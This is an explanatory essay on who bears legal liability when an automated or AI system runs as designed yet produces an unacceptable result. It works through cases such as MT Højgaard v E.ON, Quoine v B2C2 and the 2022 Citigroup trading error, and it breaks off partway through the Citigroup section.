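# Liability when an AI system runs as designed but produces an unacceptable result

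## What it means to run as designed, and what the law asks instead

Liability is the legal responsibility to pay for a loss or put it right. When a machine or a program causes the loss, the dispute usually begins with a malfunction, such as a brake that jams or a program that crashes. Disputes are more awkward when an automated system behaves exactly as its code, training or written requirements provide, but produces a result that no competent professional would accept. For example, a trading program might sell at an absurd price, or a program that reads medical scans might miss a large tumour. The people who built or run the system then reply that it worked as designed.

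Whether it helps to reply that the system ran as designed depends on who is complaining and on what legal ground. A customer can rely on the contract, but a stranger usually has none and must turn to tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. The claim may be against the developer, who built the system, or the deployer, who used it on other people or on their behalf, and a reply that protects one may not protect the other. Courts developed most of the rules in cases about ships, bridges and machine parts, long before anyone trained an AI model. A case about wind turbines shows how those rules work.

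### A standard with a wrong number in it

In May 2006 two companies in the energy group E.ON invited tenders for the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard won the work. E.ON's technical requirements obliged the contractor to design the foundations in accordance with J101, an international standard for offshore turbines published by Det Norske Veritas (DNV), an independent certification agency based in Norway. The same paragraph obliged it to "ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect". Lord Neuberger (2017) set out these terms for a unanimous UK Supreme Court in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*.

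Each foundation had a steel pile just over four metres across. A steel sleeve called the transition piece, about eight metres long and weighing some 120 tonnes, fitted over the top of the pile, and grout filled the gap between them. The grip between grout and steel kept the sleeve from sliding down. A designer could strengthen that grip with shear keys, which are raised ridges on the steel, or show that the joint did not need them. The J101 formula for the joint's strength contained a term, δ, for the height of the irregularities on the steel surface, and a note set δ at 0.00037 times the outer radius of the pile. For a radius of two metres, that is about 0.74 millimetres. Højgaard applied the formula, calculated that the joints were more than strong enough, and left out the shear keys.

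The value in the note was wrong by a factor of about ten. The calculation should have used a value of less than a tenth of a millimetre for the irregularities, and the joints were far weaker than it showed. DNV found the mistake in late summer 2009, after transition pieces at another wind farm, Egmond aan Zee, had started to slip. By then Højgaard had finished Robin Rigg, where the transition pieces began to slip too in April 2010. The parties agreed on €26.25 million as the cost of the repairs and left the courts to decide who should pay.

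Højgaard argued that it had taken reasonable care and followed the standard its customer chose. The trial judge rejected the negligence claim, and DNV itself had evaluated and approved the design. But Højgaard lost because clause 8.1(x) of the contract required the works to be "fit for its purpose". The contract defined fitness by reference to E.ON's requirements, which included the twenty-year life. The Court of Appeal found for Højgaard, reasoning that one line in a technical document was "too slender a thread" to support such a demanding promise. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's result against Højgaard.

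Neuberger reasoned that the two obligations did not really conflict. The requirements were expressly a minimum, and the contractor had to identify where the works needed something more rigorous. A designer who used a smaller δ would have satisfied both J101 and the twenty-year requirement. Neuberger added that he would have reached the same conclusion without the wording about minimums, and he drew on older cases. In 1886 a firm had to pay for defective iron cylinders, although the customer's own plan made the flaw unavoidable, because the firm had also promised that the cylinders would withstand a stated pressure. A year earlier a Scottish court had held a shipbuilder to its promise of a vessel that could carry 1,800 tons, even though no ship built to the approved model could have done so.

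The ruling is limited because each case depends on its own contract. Neuberger accepted that under some contracts the promised result might cover only the parts of the design that the customer had not prescribed. He also left open whether Højgaard had promised foundations that would last twenty years or a design that should make them last that long, because it had broken the promise either way. The contract barred most claims over defects discovered more than 24 months after handover. If the slipping had started in the third year, E.ON would probably have borne the cost itself.

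The trial judge found that Højgaard did roughly what a competent contractor would have done at Robin Rigg. It paid because it had promised a result. DNV, which had published the error and then approved a design that relied on it, was not a party to the case.

Sellers of early business software could also be liable for a system that was programmed as agreed. *Computer Transactions* (Chandler, 1977) describes Clements Auto Co. v. Service Bureau Corp. (1969), in which a company bought an automated accounting system to control its stock. The vendor supplied the agreed programming, but the system failed because entering data was slow and error-prone, and the customer assigned two full-time executives to supervise it. The contract disclaimed all but its express warranties, so the contract claims failed. The vendor still owed $480,811.33 for misrepresentation, because its representatives had told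 the customer that the whole system would be an effective tool. In Farris Engineering v. Service Bureau Corp., decided in New Jersey two years earlier, a clause limiting damages to the contract price protected the seller from the customer's claim for its wider losses.

### When the buyer supplies the design

American law has an apparent exception, the contract-specifications defence. A manufacturer that builds a product to the buyer's design is not liable for a defect in that design unless the design is so plainly dangerous that no reasonable manufacturer would follow it. A federal appeals court relied on the rule in *Spangler v. Kranco, Inc.* (1973), and the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire quoted a later version in *Bernard v. Grumman* (1995). The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, explains the reasoning behind the rule. A contractor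 has no general duty to second-guess the plans it receives, and is liable only if a competent contractor would have seen a grave chance of danger.

Højgaard and the American defence mostly concern different claimants. A customer who sues on a promise has to show only that they did not get what was promised. The American defence protects the maker against people injured by its product, who have no promise to rely on and must show a defect or a lack of care.

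American states disagree about whether a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it followed someone else's plans. The defence depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, so injured people argue that it should not apply where a manufacturer can be liable without being careless. The plaintiffs in Bernard made that argument to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire. The law firm MGC's *It's All in the Details* lists New Jersey, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin among the states that accept it. Where the defence is available, MGC advises a manufacturer to show that it followed someone else's plans, that it took no part in the design, and that the complaint is not about a manufacturing flaw.

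The condition about taking no part in the design would matter a great deal for software. A programmer who implements a client's formula line by line can meet it. Højgaard would not have met it, because although it worked to E.ON's chosen standard, it decided to omit the shear keys and instructed an engineering firm, Rambøll, to draw up the detailed joints. A developer whose client asks for a certain accuracy, and who then chooses the data, type of model and training method, has made most of the design decisions and will find it hard to describe the design as the client's.

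The exception for plainly dangerous designs would have made little difference at Robin Rigg either, because nobody could tell from reading the figure 0.00037 that it should have been about 0.000037.

### Correct programs and defective products

Software engineers have terms for the gap between meeting a specification and serving its purpose. A specification states what a system must do. Verification checks that the system meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification serves the real purpose. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed these checks as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product?

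DNV's approval of the Robin Rigg design was verification. A checker who works from the same document as the designer inherits every mistake in it, and here DNV had also published the document. E.ON's requirements called for something closer to validation, because a contractor that omitted shear keys had to demonstrate with test data that the grouted joint could carry the load. A physical test does not rely on the formula, so it can expose a wrong value of δ.

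In computer science, correctness is a relation between a program and a specification. The standard notation comes from the computer scientist Tony Hoare. Let P be a condition on the inputs, C the program, and Q the condition that the output has to satisfy. The statement

{P} C {Q}

means that if P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. A proof of such a statement can cover every permitted input, which testing can seldom do. It leaves entirely open whether Q was the right condition to want. A program that evaluated the J101 formula flawlessly, with the published δ, would have been correct in this sense and would have passed the joints at Robin Rigg.

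Courts judge whether a product is defective by comparing it with the safety that people may expect, another design that the maker could have used, or the warnings that should have come with it. A program can therefore meet its specification and still be defective. Conversely, a program that prints dates in the wrong format violates its specification, but if nobody suffers a loss, nobody has a claim for one.

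### Carelessness, and defects without carelessness

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take. It depends on the defendant's conduct, and a defendant can be liable to someone it never dealt with. Chandler reports a 1973 case in which a data-processing firm made errors in figures for an appraiser, a school district underinsured a building as a result, and the building burned down. The firm had no contract with the district, but the court allowed the negligence claim to go ahead because the firm knew the district would rely on the figures.

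The law holds professionals to the standard of a competent member of their profession. The classic English statement of this standard is Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). A patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy and complained that the doctor had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do otherwise. The jury found for the hospital.

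Taken alone, the Bolam test would let a profession set its own standard. The House of Lords limited it in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), which concerned a small boy with breathing difficulties whom a hospital doctor had failed to attend. Experts disagreed over whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his airway. The claim failed, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that the supporting expert opinion must have a logical basis, and that in a rare case a judge may reject a professional practice that cannot withstand logical analysis. American judges had taken a similar view of industry custom. Bigelow (1977), in *Introduction*, describes the T. J. Hooper case of 1932, in which a tug without a radio missed news of an approaching storm and lost its barges. The court held that the owner had a duty to provide a radio even though tugs did not customarily carry them.

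Following a respected standard is good evidence of care, and it helped Højgaard defeat the negligence claim. But it no longer protects a defendant once a court can see that the practice makes no sense.

Strict liability, by contrast, does not require proof that the defendant was careless, and it is the usual starting point for harm caused by products. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sets out the three kinds of product defect that American law recognises. If a ladder leaves the factory with a cracked rung, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its intended design. If the design calls for rungs too thin to hold an adult, every ladder has a design defect, even those built exactly as designed. If a sound ladder slides on wet tile and the maker never mentioned that risk, the defect is a failure to warn.

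Suppose the ladder's maker proves that the ladder matched the drawings exactly. That defeats a claim that a rung was cracked, but it strengthens a claim that the rungs were designed too thin, because the maker has shown that the danger came from the drawings and that every other ladder built from them shares it. Similarly, logs showing that a program ran exactly as designed are evidence against a manufacturing defect. If the claim is of a design defect, the logs only confirm what the claimant already alleged, and the court must still decide whether the design was acceptable. Many American courts do this by weighing the design's risks against its benefits (the risk-utility test).

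The first question is whether software is a product at all. Gabison and Xian describe it as part product and part service, and they suggest that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, become more like services as their autonomy grows. Harm from a service normally leads to a negligence claim. Other scholars they cite would keep AI under strict product liability because users can neither inspect nor repair it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product.

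### What "as designed" means for a trained model

"It ran as designed" has a fairly settled meaning when people write a program line by line, because somebody chose each rule and somebody else can read it. A trained model has few such rules. Its developer writes code that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs on training examples score well. The model's behaviour comes from these weights, which nobody wrote by hand, so "it ran as designed" can mean three different things.

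Running as designed may mean that the computer executed the model's code and did the arithmetic without error. This is true of almost every output, sensible or absurd, so it rules out little more than a corrupted file or a failing chip.

A developer may instead mean that the model behaved as its training made it behave. In that case, the weights in use are the ones that training produced, and nobody tampered with the data. This is worth proving, because someone could have installed the wrong version. But a model can meet this description and still produce bad outputs. If the training scans contained few tumours near the edge of the image, the model may have learned to ignore the edge, and it would then miss a tumour there because of its training.

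The phrase may also mean that the model did what its developer intended. This can be false even when every mechanical step went right. Proving it requires evidence of what the developer wrote down, what it tested for, and which known faults it accepted at release. When a defendant says that a model ran as designed, the evidence usually supports one of the mechanical senses, but the listener takes the claim to be about the developer's intent.

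The choice also affects which kind of defect a claimant can allege. If the design is the set of trained weights, every copy of the model matches it, so a claimant harmed by a bad output can allege only a design defect. If the design is what the developer intended, a model that ignores the edge of a scan departs from its intended design, which is how the law defines a manufacturing defect. A claimant would prefer the second definition because it avoids having to argue about whether a better design was available. But for many outputs, the developer had no intention to compare them with. Gabison and Xian point out that instructions to an AI agent are normally incomplete because it is impractical to foresee every situation when specifying a task. They also collect findings that language models may behave differently when a user merely rephrases a request.

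### Ninety-five cancers out of a hundred

A worked example brings these distinctions together. A clinic buys a model to screen scans for cancer, with a specification that it must catch 95% of cancers. It reads 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a cancer. It catches 95 and misses five:

95 ÷ 100 = 95%

The model has met its specification exactly. Four of the five missed tumours are faint, and good radiologists might well have missed them too. The fifth is large and bright, and any radiologist would have seen it.

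The specification limits only the total number of misses, so a program could miss any five of the 100 cancers, including that tumour, and still meet it. It also sets no limit on false alarms, so a program that marked all 10,000 scans as suspicious would catch every cancer and pass. Verification would find nothing wrong in either case, but validation would start from what the clinic wanted, which presumably included never missing an obvious tumour.

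The law considers each of the five patients' claims separately. If a radiologist had read the scans alone, the four patients with faint tumours would probably lose under Bolam, since a responsible body of radiologists could have missed the same thing. The patient with the large tumour would win, and the radiologist's excellent record on the other scans would be no defence. A model cannot itself be negligent, because it is not a legal person, so this patient has to show that somebody was careless. The clinic may have been careless in letting the model clear scans that no radiologist looked at, or the developer in releasing the model after seeing misses of this kind in testing. The patient could also claim that the product was defective. A manufacturing defect claim fails, at least if the design is the trained weights. A design defect claim depends on whether a feasible change would have caught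 the tumour, and a warning claim depends on whether the developer told the clinic that the model could miss even obvious tumours.

Suppose the radiologists who used to read these scans caught 85 of every 100 cancers, ten fewer than the model. The clinic could then fairly argue that a rule punishing it for one absurd miss might push it back to a method that leaves more people with undetected cancer. This is a strong argument that adopting the model was reasonable, but a much weaker one for having no protection against the absurd miss if some precaution would have caught it and kept the ten extra detections.

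Output review, in which a person or another program checks the system's result before it takes effect, could catch the missed tumour only if it covered the scans that the model called clear, not just the ones it flagged. There could be as many as 9,905 clear scans, and having radiologists reread them all would cancel most of the saving. A second program, built differently and looking only for large lesions, would cost far less. It would also cost far less to add a requirement to the specification that the model catch every tumour above a stated size, along with tests to enforce it.

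### The forms of the defence, and two early answers

A defendant in the clinic's or the developer's position can put the argument in several ways. It can say that the system followed its specification, as Højgaard argued, but this fails against someone to whom the defendant promised a result. It can say that the system followed the user's instruction, which shifts attention to the user and raises the question of whether a sensible system should have queried the instruction first. It can say that the system acted on its own and no human chose the outcome, an argument that California now bars by statute. Or it can say that the user had a warning, which answers a claim of failure to warn but does not show that the design was sound. A defendant will struggle to argue both that the system merely obeyed and that it acted on its own.

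American courts heard early versions of these arguments soon after companies computerized their accounts. Chandler describes a run of cases against Ford Motor Credit, which lent money to car buyers. In a 1967 Georgia case, the computer listed a Mrs Hitchcock's account as overdue, apparently because the accounting department had failed to enter her payments. When an agent came for the car, she showed him two money-order receipts and a copy of a cashier's check. He reported this to his superiors, who told him to take the car. The appeal court upheld exemplary damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Kentucky's highest court did the same in Ford Motor Credit v. Swarens (1969), and commented, "Trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense". The judges tied the remark to the facts of the case, in which the company had had obvious and repeated chances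 to avoid the error.

In Hitchcock's case, at least, nothing suggests that the computer malfunctioned. It listed the account as unpaid because nobody had recorded the payments. A clerk who had the receipts would have corrected the ledger and not had the car repossessed.

*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (Murrah, 1972) was a more direct test of the argument that the machine did what it was told. According to Judge Murrah, Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. By Monday 6 October an adjuster and a claims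 superintendent both knew the facts and doubted that Bockhorst was covered. The department that handled policies nevertheless entered the payment into its computer, which issued a reinstatement effective from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the reinstatement to Bockhorst on 10 October and waited until 18 November to tell him that he had no cover.

The company argued that the reinstatement was unavoidable because an unimaginative machine had produced it, and that it had never knowingly given up its right to refuse. Murrah rejected both points. State Farm conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer had the agent reported the accident, so the result was avoidable. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," he wrote. One part of a company is also responsible for what another part knows. State Farm had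 to honour the policy because it had waived its right to refuse, which in law means deliberately giving up a known right. A competent underwriter who had the file would have held the application back, and somebody at the company could have stopped the letter in the four days after its claims staff learned of the accident.

A breakdown could leave a company in a better legal position than normal operation. Chandler compares these cases with one in which a bank missed the deadline for returning two checks because its newly installed computer had failed. The bank escaped liability because a statute excused delays in an emergency and the bank had worked diligently to repair the machine and process the checks by other means. State Farm's computer had worked perfectly, so the company could blame only its own staff.

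Bockhorst and the Ford cases were easier than many later ones because in each, someone at the company had the facts and could have acted on them. They do not settle what happens when nobody knows anything is wrong until the output has taken effect. Palmer v. Columbia Gas of Ohio, decided in the early 1970s, came closer to that problem. The gas company's computer ordered the supply cut off when its records showed an unpaid bill, and some of the records were wrong. Bigelow reports that the court held that cutting off the gas with no human review of the computer's notice violated the customers' constitutional right to due process. The ruling made output review a legal duty, but a narrow one. The Constitution applied only because the state regulated gas companies so closely, and Chandler notes that by 1975 the same appeals court had confined the due-process ruling to its facts.

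## A trading program that sold at 250 times the market price: Quoine v B2C2

On the night of 19 April 2017, a computer program sold ether, a digital currency, for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate, and another program bought it. Both programs ran as designed, and nobody knew about the trades until hours later. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled them the next day, and the seller, B2C2, sued. B2C2 won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). It won again on the main claim in the Singapore Court of Appeal, by four judges to one (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020).

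### Six days without outside prices

Quoine, a Singapore company, ran an online exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies with one another. An exchange lists its customers' offers in an order book. It also needs market makers, who keep offers to buy and sell open and earn the gap between the two prices. Quoine was its own main market maker. Its chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, put its share of the platform's market-making trades at about 98%. A program called the Quoter collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders.

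On 13 April Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems and forgot to make the matching change to the Quoter. The Quoter stopped receiving outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin. The fault should have triggered an alert, but somebody had disabled alerts of that kind, and Quoine noticed nothing for six days. Meanwhile customers used up the old orders.

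Two customers, the firm Pulsar Trading Capital and Mr Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade with. The platform constantly checked whether such borrowers could repay by calculating the cost of closing their positions at current order-book prices. If their collateral fell too low, the platform closed the positions by buying back ether at the best available price. Late on 19 April, the order book had so few orders left that both customers failed the check.

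The Singapore International Commercial Court used the trading records to reconstruct what happened next. At 11.31 p.m. the platform began buying ether for Pulsar, at first for about 0.039 bitcoin each. It filled the last of Quoine's old orders at 0.042, then took other traders' offers at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. At 11.52 p.m. B2C2, an English market-making firm, placed sell orders at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin, and the platform filled them because nobody was offering ether for less. A minute later, the platform started closing Mr Tomita's position.

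B2C2's program sold 309.2518 ether that night for about 3,092.5 bitcoin. At the going rate of 0.04, the same ether would have fetched

309.2518 × 0.04 ≈ 12.4 bitcoin

so B2C2 received about 3,080 bitcoin more than the ether was worth. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account. At the market rate that would have bought about 338 ether, more than B2C2 sold to both customers together. At 10 bitcoin each it would have bought less than one and a half. The platform debited Pulsar more than 3,000 bitcoin anyway, because it had no check on whether a customer could pay for a forced purchase. Under cross-examination, Lozada agreed that it had matched the orders as designed, and he blamed the design.

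### Why the fallback price was ten bitcoin

Maxime Boonen, B2C2's co-founder, had written nearly all of its trading software. The program's first pricing step read the best 20 orders on each side of an exchange's order book, ignored the very small ones and calculated a price, which later steps adjusted. If the order book had been empty, this step could not have calculated a price, and the program would have stopped with an error. Boonen wanted the program to run day and night without supervision, so he had it add invented "deep prices" to its internal copy of the order book.

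Any number would have kept the program running, but Boonen wanted one that B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody traded on it. For sales of ether, he started with a figure close to infinity and later used a general figure that worked out at about 50 bitcoin. In June 2016 he gave each currency pair its own figure, partly because B2C2 had begun trading bitcoin against the volatile South African rand. He set the price of ether at 10 bitcoin. He thought 50 was too high to protect B2C2 if the market moved sharply or another part of his code had a bug. He also admitted choosing a figure that exchanges would be unlikely to reject.

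Quoine's expert witness, Vikram Kapoor, suspected a trap. When he simulated an empty book, B2C2's program sent out the extreme sell order but held back the matching buy order because it was too small. The program limited the size of its sell orders, but it calculated size by multiplying the quantity of ether by an internal benchmark of $50 rather than by its asking price. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, accepted Boonen's account and found that he had mainly wanted to keep the system running and protect it from losses, and had taken the chance of a profit if something very unlikely happened. Thorley called this opportunistic but not sinister.

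The deep price protected B2C2 from a crash and from selling too cheaply, but it did nothing to limit the harm to a buyer. It was therefore a "fail-safe", as the appeal court's official summary describes it, only for B2C2. A program that stopped quoting when it had no prices would have been safer for everyone else, but Boonen had rejected that option because he wanted continuous trading.

A competent trader would have looked at other exchanges, seen ether at about 0.04, and realised that something had broken. Boonen realised this the next morning and emailed Quoine at 6.15 under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown", asking it to call urgently.

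### The exchange's own terms

Quoine's agreement with its users provided that once the platform had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine broke that term by cancelling the trades, unless it had another legal basis for cancelling them.

Quoine pointed to a risk statement that it had put on its website four weeks earlier. One sentence there allowed it to cancel a transaction that took effect at an "aberrant value". All five appeal judges held that the sentence had never become part of the agreement, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that their terms had changed. The majority added that the sentence would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the system had miscalculated, and these prices were exactly what B2C2's program was meant to ask. Thorley had thought the wording clear enough to enforce if it had been part of the contract. Quoine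 also asked the court to imply a right to reverse abnormal trades, but a court will not imply a term that contradicts an express one.

Like Højgaard, Quoine was held to its contract. Quoine had written the terms itself, and Daley (2019), a law-firm commentary on the trial, pointed to their "evident inadequacies". Quoine's remaining argument was that the trades had never been valid.

### Whose knowledge counts

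A contract generally binds people to what they appeared to agree, whatever they privately believed. Unilateral mistake is an exception that applies when one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. In Singapore's leading case, decided in 2005, a website mistakenly offered a $3,854 laser printer for $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 printers before the seller noticed. Several buyers sued for delivery and lost because the court found they had known the price was an error.

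The doctrine takes two forms in Singapore. At common law, the other side must actually have known of the mistake or deliberately avoided learning of it, and the contract is then void, as if it had never existed. Equity, a body of rules that developed to soften the common law, can help when the other side merely ought to have known (constructive knowledge), but only if that side also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning it stands until a court sets it aside, which the court can refuse to do if innocent third parties would suffer.

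Neither form is easy to apply when no human knew about the trade. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on an exchange floor just before the deal, and to decide what they would have known and agreed to. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, called this "wholly artificial". The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not negotiated a chance to check the result before it became final.

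The majority looked instead at the programmer's state of mind. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to a person's choices. A court should therefore decide whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. Thorley had considered Boonen's state of mind when Boonen wrote the code. The majority extended the inquiry to the time of the contract and to whoever was running the program. Otherwise the doctrine would not apply to someone who discovered a fault and left the program running to profit from it.

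Legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised this approach when Thorley first used it, and the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted them. They saw a problem with whichever date a court uses to assess knowledge. If only knowledge at the time of the trade counts, anyone who trades through a program is immune, but if earlier knowledge counts, the programmer has to predict the future. Menon answered that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, so someone who writes a program to exploit faulty exchanges does not have to predict which password will fail.

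Quoine lost on the facts for two reasons. The majority held that Pulsar and Mr Tomita had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. A false assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void at common law, even if the other side knows about it. The majority also accepted that Boonen had never thought about customers trading with borrowed ether. He would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". His email proved only what he knew afterwards, and it was an odd email to send if he had been waiting for the exchange to fail.

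So the trades stood, and Quoine was liable for breach of contract. The trial court had also found that Quoine held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, but the appeal court reversed that finding. Thorley had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much since 2017, and had left damages to a later hearing. Neither court decided whether Pulsar and Mr Tomita could recover their own losses from Quoine.

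### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He agreed with most of the majority's reasoning on the contract, and that the common-law doctrine of mistake did not apply. He did not want to extend that doctrine, because a program might resell what it had bought before any human noticed. But he thought equity was flexible enough to deal with a fundamental mistake of this kind.

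Mance's main objection was that the majority overlooked the evidence that courts usually rely on in mistake cases. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a buyer who knows the market can see the mistake. The majority considered what Boonen had thought about all possible trades at ten bitcoin, most of them imaginary, and ignored the state of the market when the actual trades happened. Since Boonen could always say that some extraordinary event might justify the price, Quoine could hardly ever win. No such event had occurred. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and Mance thought Boonen could not have believed for more than a second that the market had moved.

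Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have attributed the trades to anything but a gross error. It would not matter whether that trader learned of them beforehand, at the time or the next morning. He thought Boonen's email made the error "doubly obvious". Mance argued that the law already judges people by what a reasonable person would have understood, including when it interprets contracts. He saw no reason to abandon that approach just because the parties had delegated their dealings to machines.

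Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness justified a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. People who make mistakes have usually been careless, he reasoned, and the same breakdown could have happened without carelessness, for instance if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Quoine could have written better terms, but so could many people whom the law protects against misrepresentation or duress. Mance also did not think unconscionable conduct was necessary in a case like this. If it was, he found it in B2C2's insistence on keeping a benefit that it had immediately recognised as the product of a major error.

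### Certainty and third parties

The majority's rule gives an honest programmer a good deal of certainty, because the trades will stand if the program does what he intended and he set no trap. The other side has much less certainty, because a customer who finds a purchase at ten bitcoin in its account cannot tell whether the trade is binding without knowing what a stranger was thinking when he wrote the code. Here the court needed expert evidence on B2C2's confidential software and a long cross-examination of Boonen to find out.

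Mance's test depends more on evidence that both sides can check, such as prices on other exchanges, but it is hard to know where to draw the line. The platform also bought ether that night at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. One bitcoin was 25 times the going rate and looks like an obvious error, but 0.05 was only a quarter above it and could have been a poor price in a thin market. Traders would have to litigate some of the cases in between. Still, the test requires error to be the only reasonable explanation, so most bad bargains would stand, and the majority's advantage on certainty seems fairly small.

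Third parties are a harder problem for Mance. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold roughly 1,000 of the 3,092 bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Mance noted that nobody had argued that these sales prevented Quoine from undoing the trades, and equity can protect the later buyers. But if B2C2 had to return all 3,092 bitcoin, it would have to replace the ones it had sold, possibly at a higher price. A court could set terms to deal with this, such as letting B2C2 hand over the sale proceeds instead. Still, the faster programs resell, the less often a court will be able to put everyone back where they started.

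### Programs that learn their own responses

Both courts confined their reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for an AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley commented that the case might have been much harder if the software, rather than its programmer, had set the price limits.

Suppose that B2C2 had trained a model by rewarding it for profit in simulated markets. Some of the simulations contain nearly empty order books, and the model learns that asking ten bitcoin is profitable in them. Nobody chose that price, and perhaps nobody knows the model does this. The model may be deterministic once training ends, in which case the majority's definition would not exclude it. But the reason for the definition would no longer apply, because the output traces back to a training process and not to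 a person's decision about price.

Applied literally, the majority's rule would usually uphold the model's trades, since no programmer would have had the required knowledge. A firm that never studied its model's behaviour would then be treated better than one that did. Constructive knowledge could reduce this difference if a court held that a competent developer would have tested the model on an empty order book and seen the result. The majority's longer time period would also help, since it would cover a firm that noticed the behaviour in its trading records and left the model running. But constructive knowledge makes a contract voidable only if there was also unconscionable conduct, and failing to test a model is more naturally described as careless than unconscionable.

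Mance's test would work without much change, because it does not depend on who chose the price. It does require a market price that an observer can compare with the trade, which ether had. A model negotiating a one-off supply contract may reach a price that looks absurd to a human but is sound, and a reasonable person might not be able to tell whether anything had gone wrong. For ordinary traded goods, though, his approach works better than the majority's when the system's behaviour is learned.

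Later discussion has not settled the disagreement. *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), a note from the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, highlighted the question of how courts should assess knowledge when deterministic programs make a contract. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, considered the case in its 2021 advice on contracts that programs perform. It concluded that existing law could accommodate these contracts without a new statute. Menon had also preferred to adapt existing doctrine, but accepted that legislation might eventually be appropriate.

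### What would have stopped the trades

Thorley listed seven errors and omissions without which Quoine would have avoided liability, or very probably would have. Most would have taken little work to fix. If the alert had not been disabled, Quoine would have had six days to correct the password problem. A better safeguard would have been to halt forced closures of customers' positions whenever the platform had no recent outside prices. Such a halt is risky in a real crash because the lender cannot sell collateral while its value falls. Quoine could have limited that risk by having a person review forced closures during the halt.

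A price band rejects any order too far from a reference price. With a reference of 0.04 bitcoin and a band of 50% either way, the platform would have refused anything above 0.06, including B2C2's orders. According to Mance, however, the outside prices on Quoine's trading screen also came through the Quoter. A band that relied on the Quoter would therefore have lost its reference on 13 April. To avoid this, a band needs either an independent source of prices or a rule that stops trading when the reference is out of date. Quoine could also have applied a band only to forced purchases, where the customer cannot refuse the price.

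Checking account balances would have limited the damage without requiring a judgment about the right price. Thorley found that the platform would then have traded only the 13.5 bitcoin in Pulsar's account, leaving Quoine to recover the rest of the loan separately. B2C2 could have added its own limit by comparing each order's asking price with prices on the other exchanges. But it had little reason to, because the check would have protected only the people it traded with, and the majority's ruling gave it no new reason. A firm has more reason to set hard limits on its outgoing orders when it stands to lose money itself, as Citigroup did in 2022.

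Quoine added a cancellation clause in September 2017. Lozada gave evidence that Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and cryptocurrency exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken already had rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades. To be enforceable, such a clause has to be in the agreement that users accept, and the exchange has to tell existing users about it. The clause should also define an erroneous price by a number, such as a percentage deviation from a named reference price, because a word like "aberrant" could lead to the same argument that Quoine lost. It also needs a short deadline for cancelling, because B2C2's program started selling its bitcoin as soon as they arrived, and cancelling the next morning would have been too late for nearly a third of them.

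## A mistyped order that the system carried out: Citigroup, 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell European shares worth $58 million, but typed the number into the wrong box and instructed the firm's software to sell $444 billion worth. The software sold about $1.4 billion of them before the trader cancelled the order. The mistake was made when entering the order, whereas the absurd price in the B2C2 case was one the programmer had chosen ten months earlier.

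Two UK regulators fined the firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, a total of about £61.6 million in May 2024. One was the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets. The other was the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

### The wrong box

A client had asked Citigroup to sell a large number of futures on a world share index, and the trader wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader used a ready-made European index in PTE, the desk's order-entry system. PTE had one box for the dollar value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. One unit cost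 $7,684.40, so the order came to

58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

which is close to the $444 billion that both regulators give for the 349 share orders PTE created.

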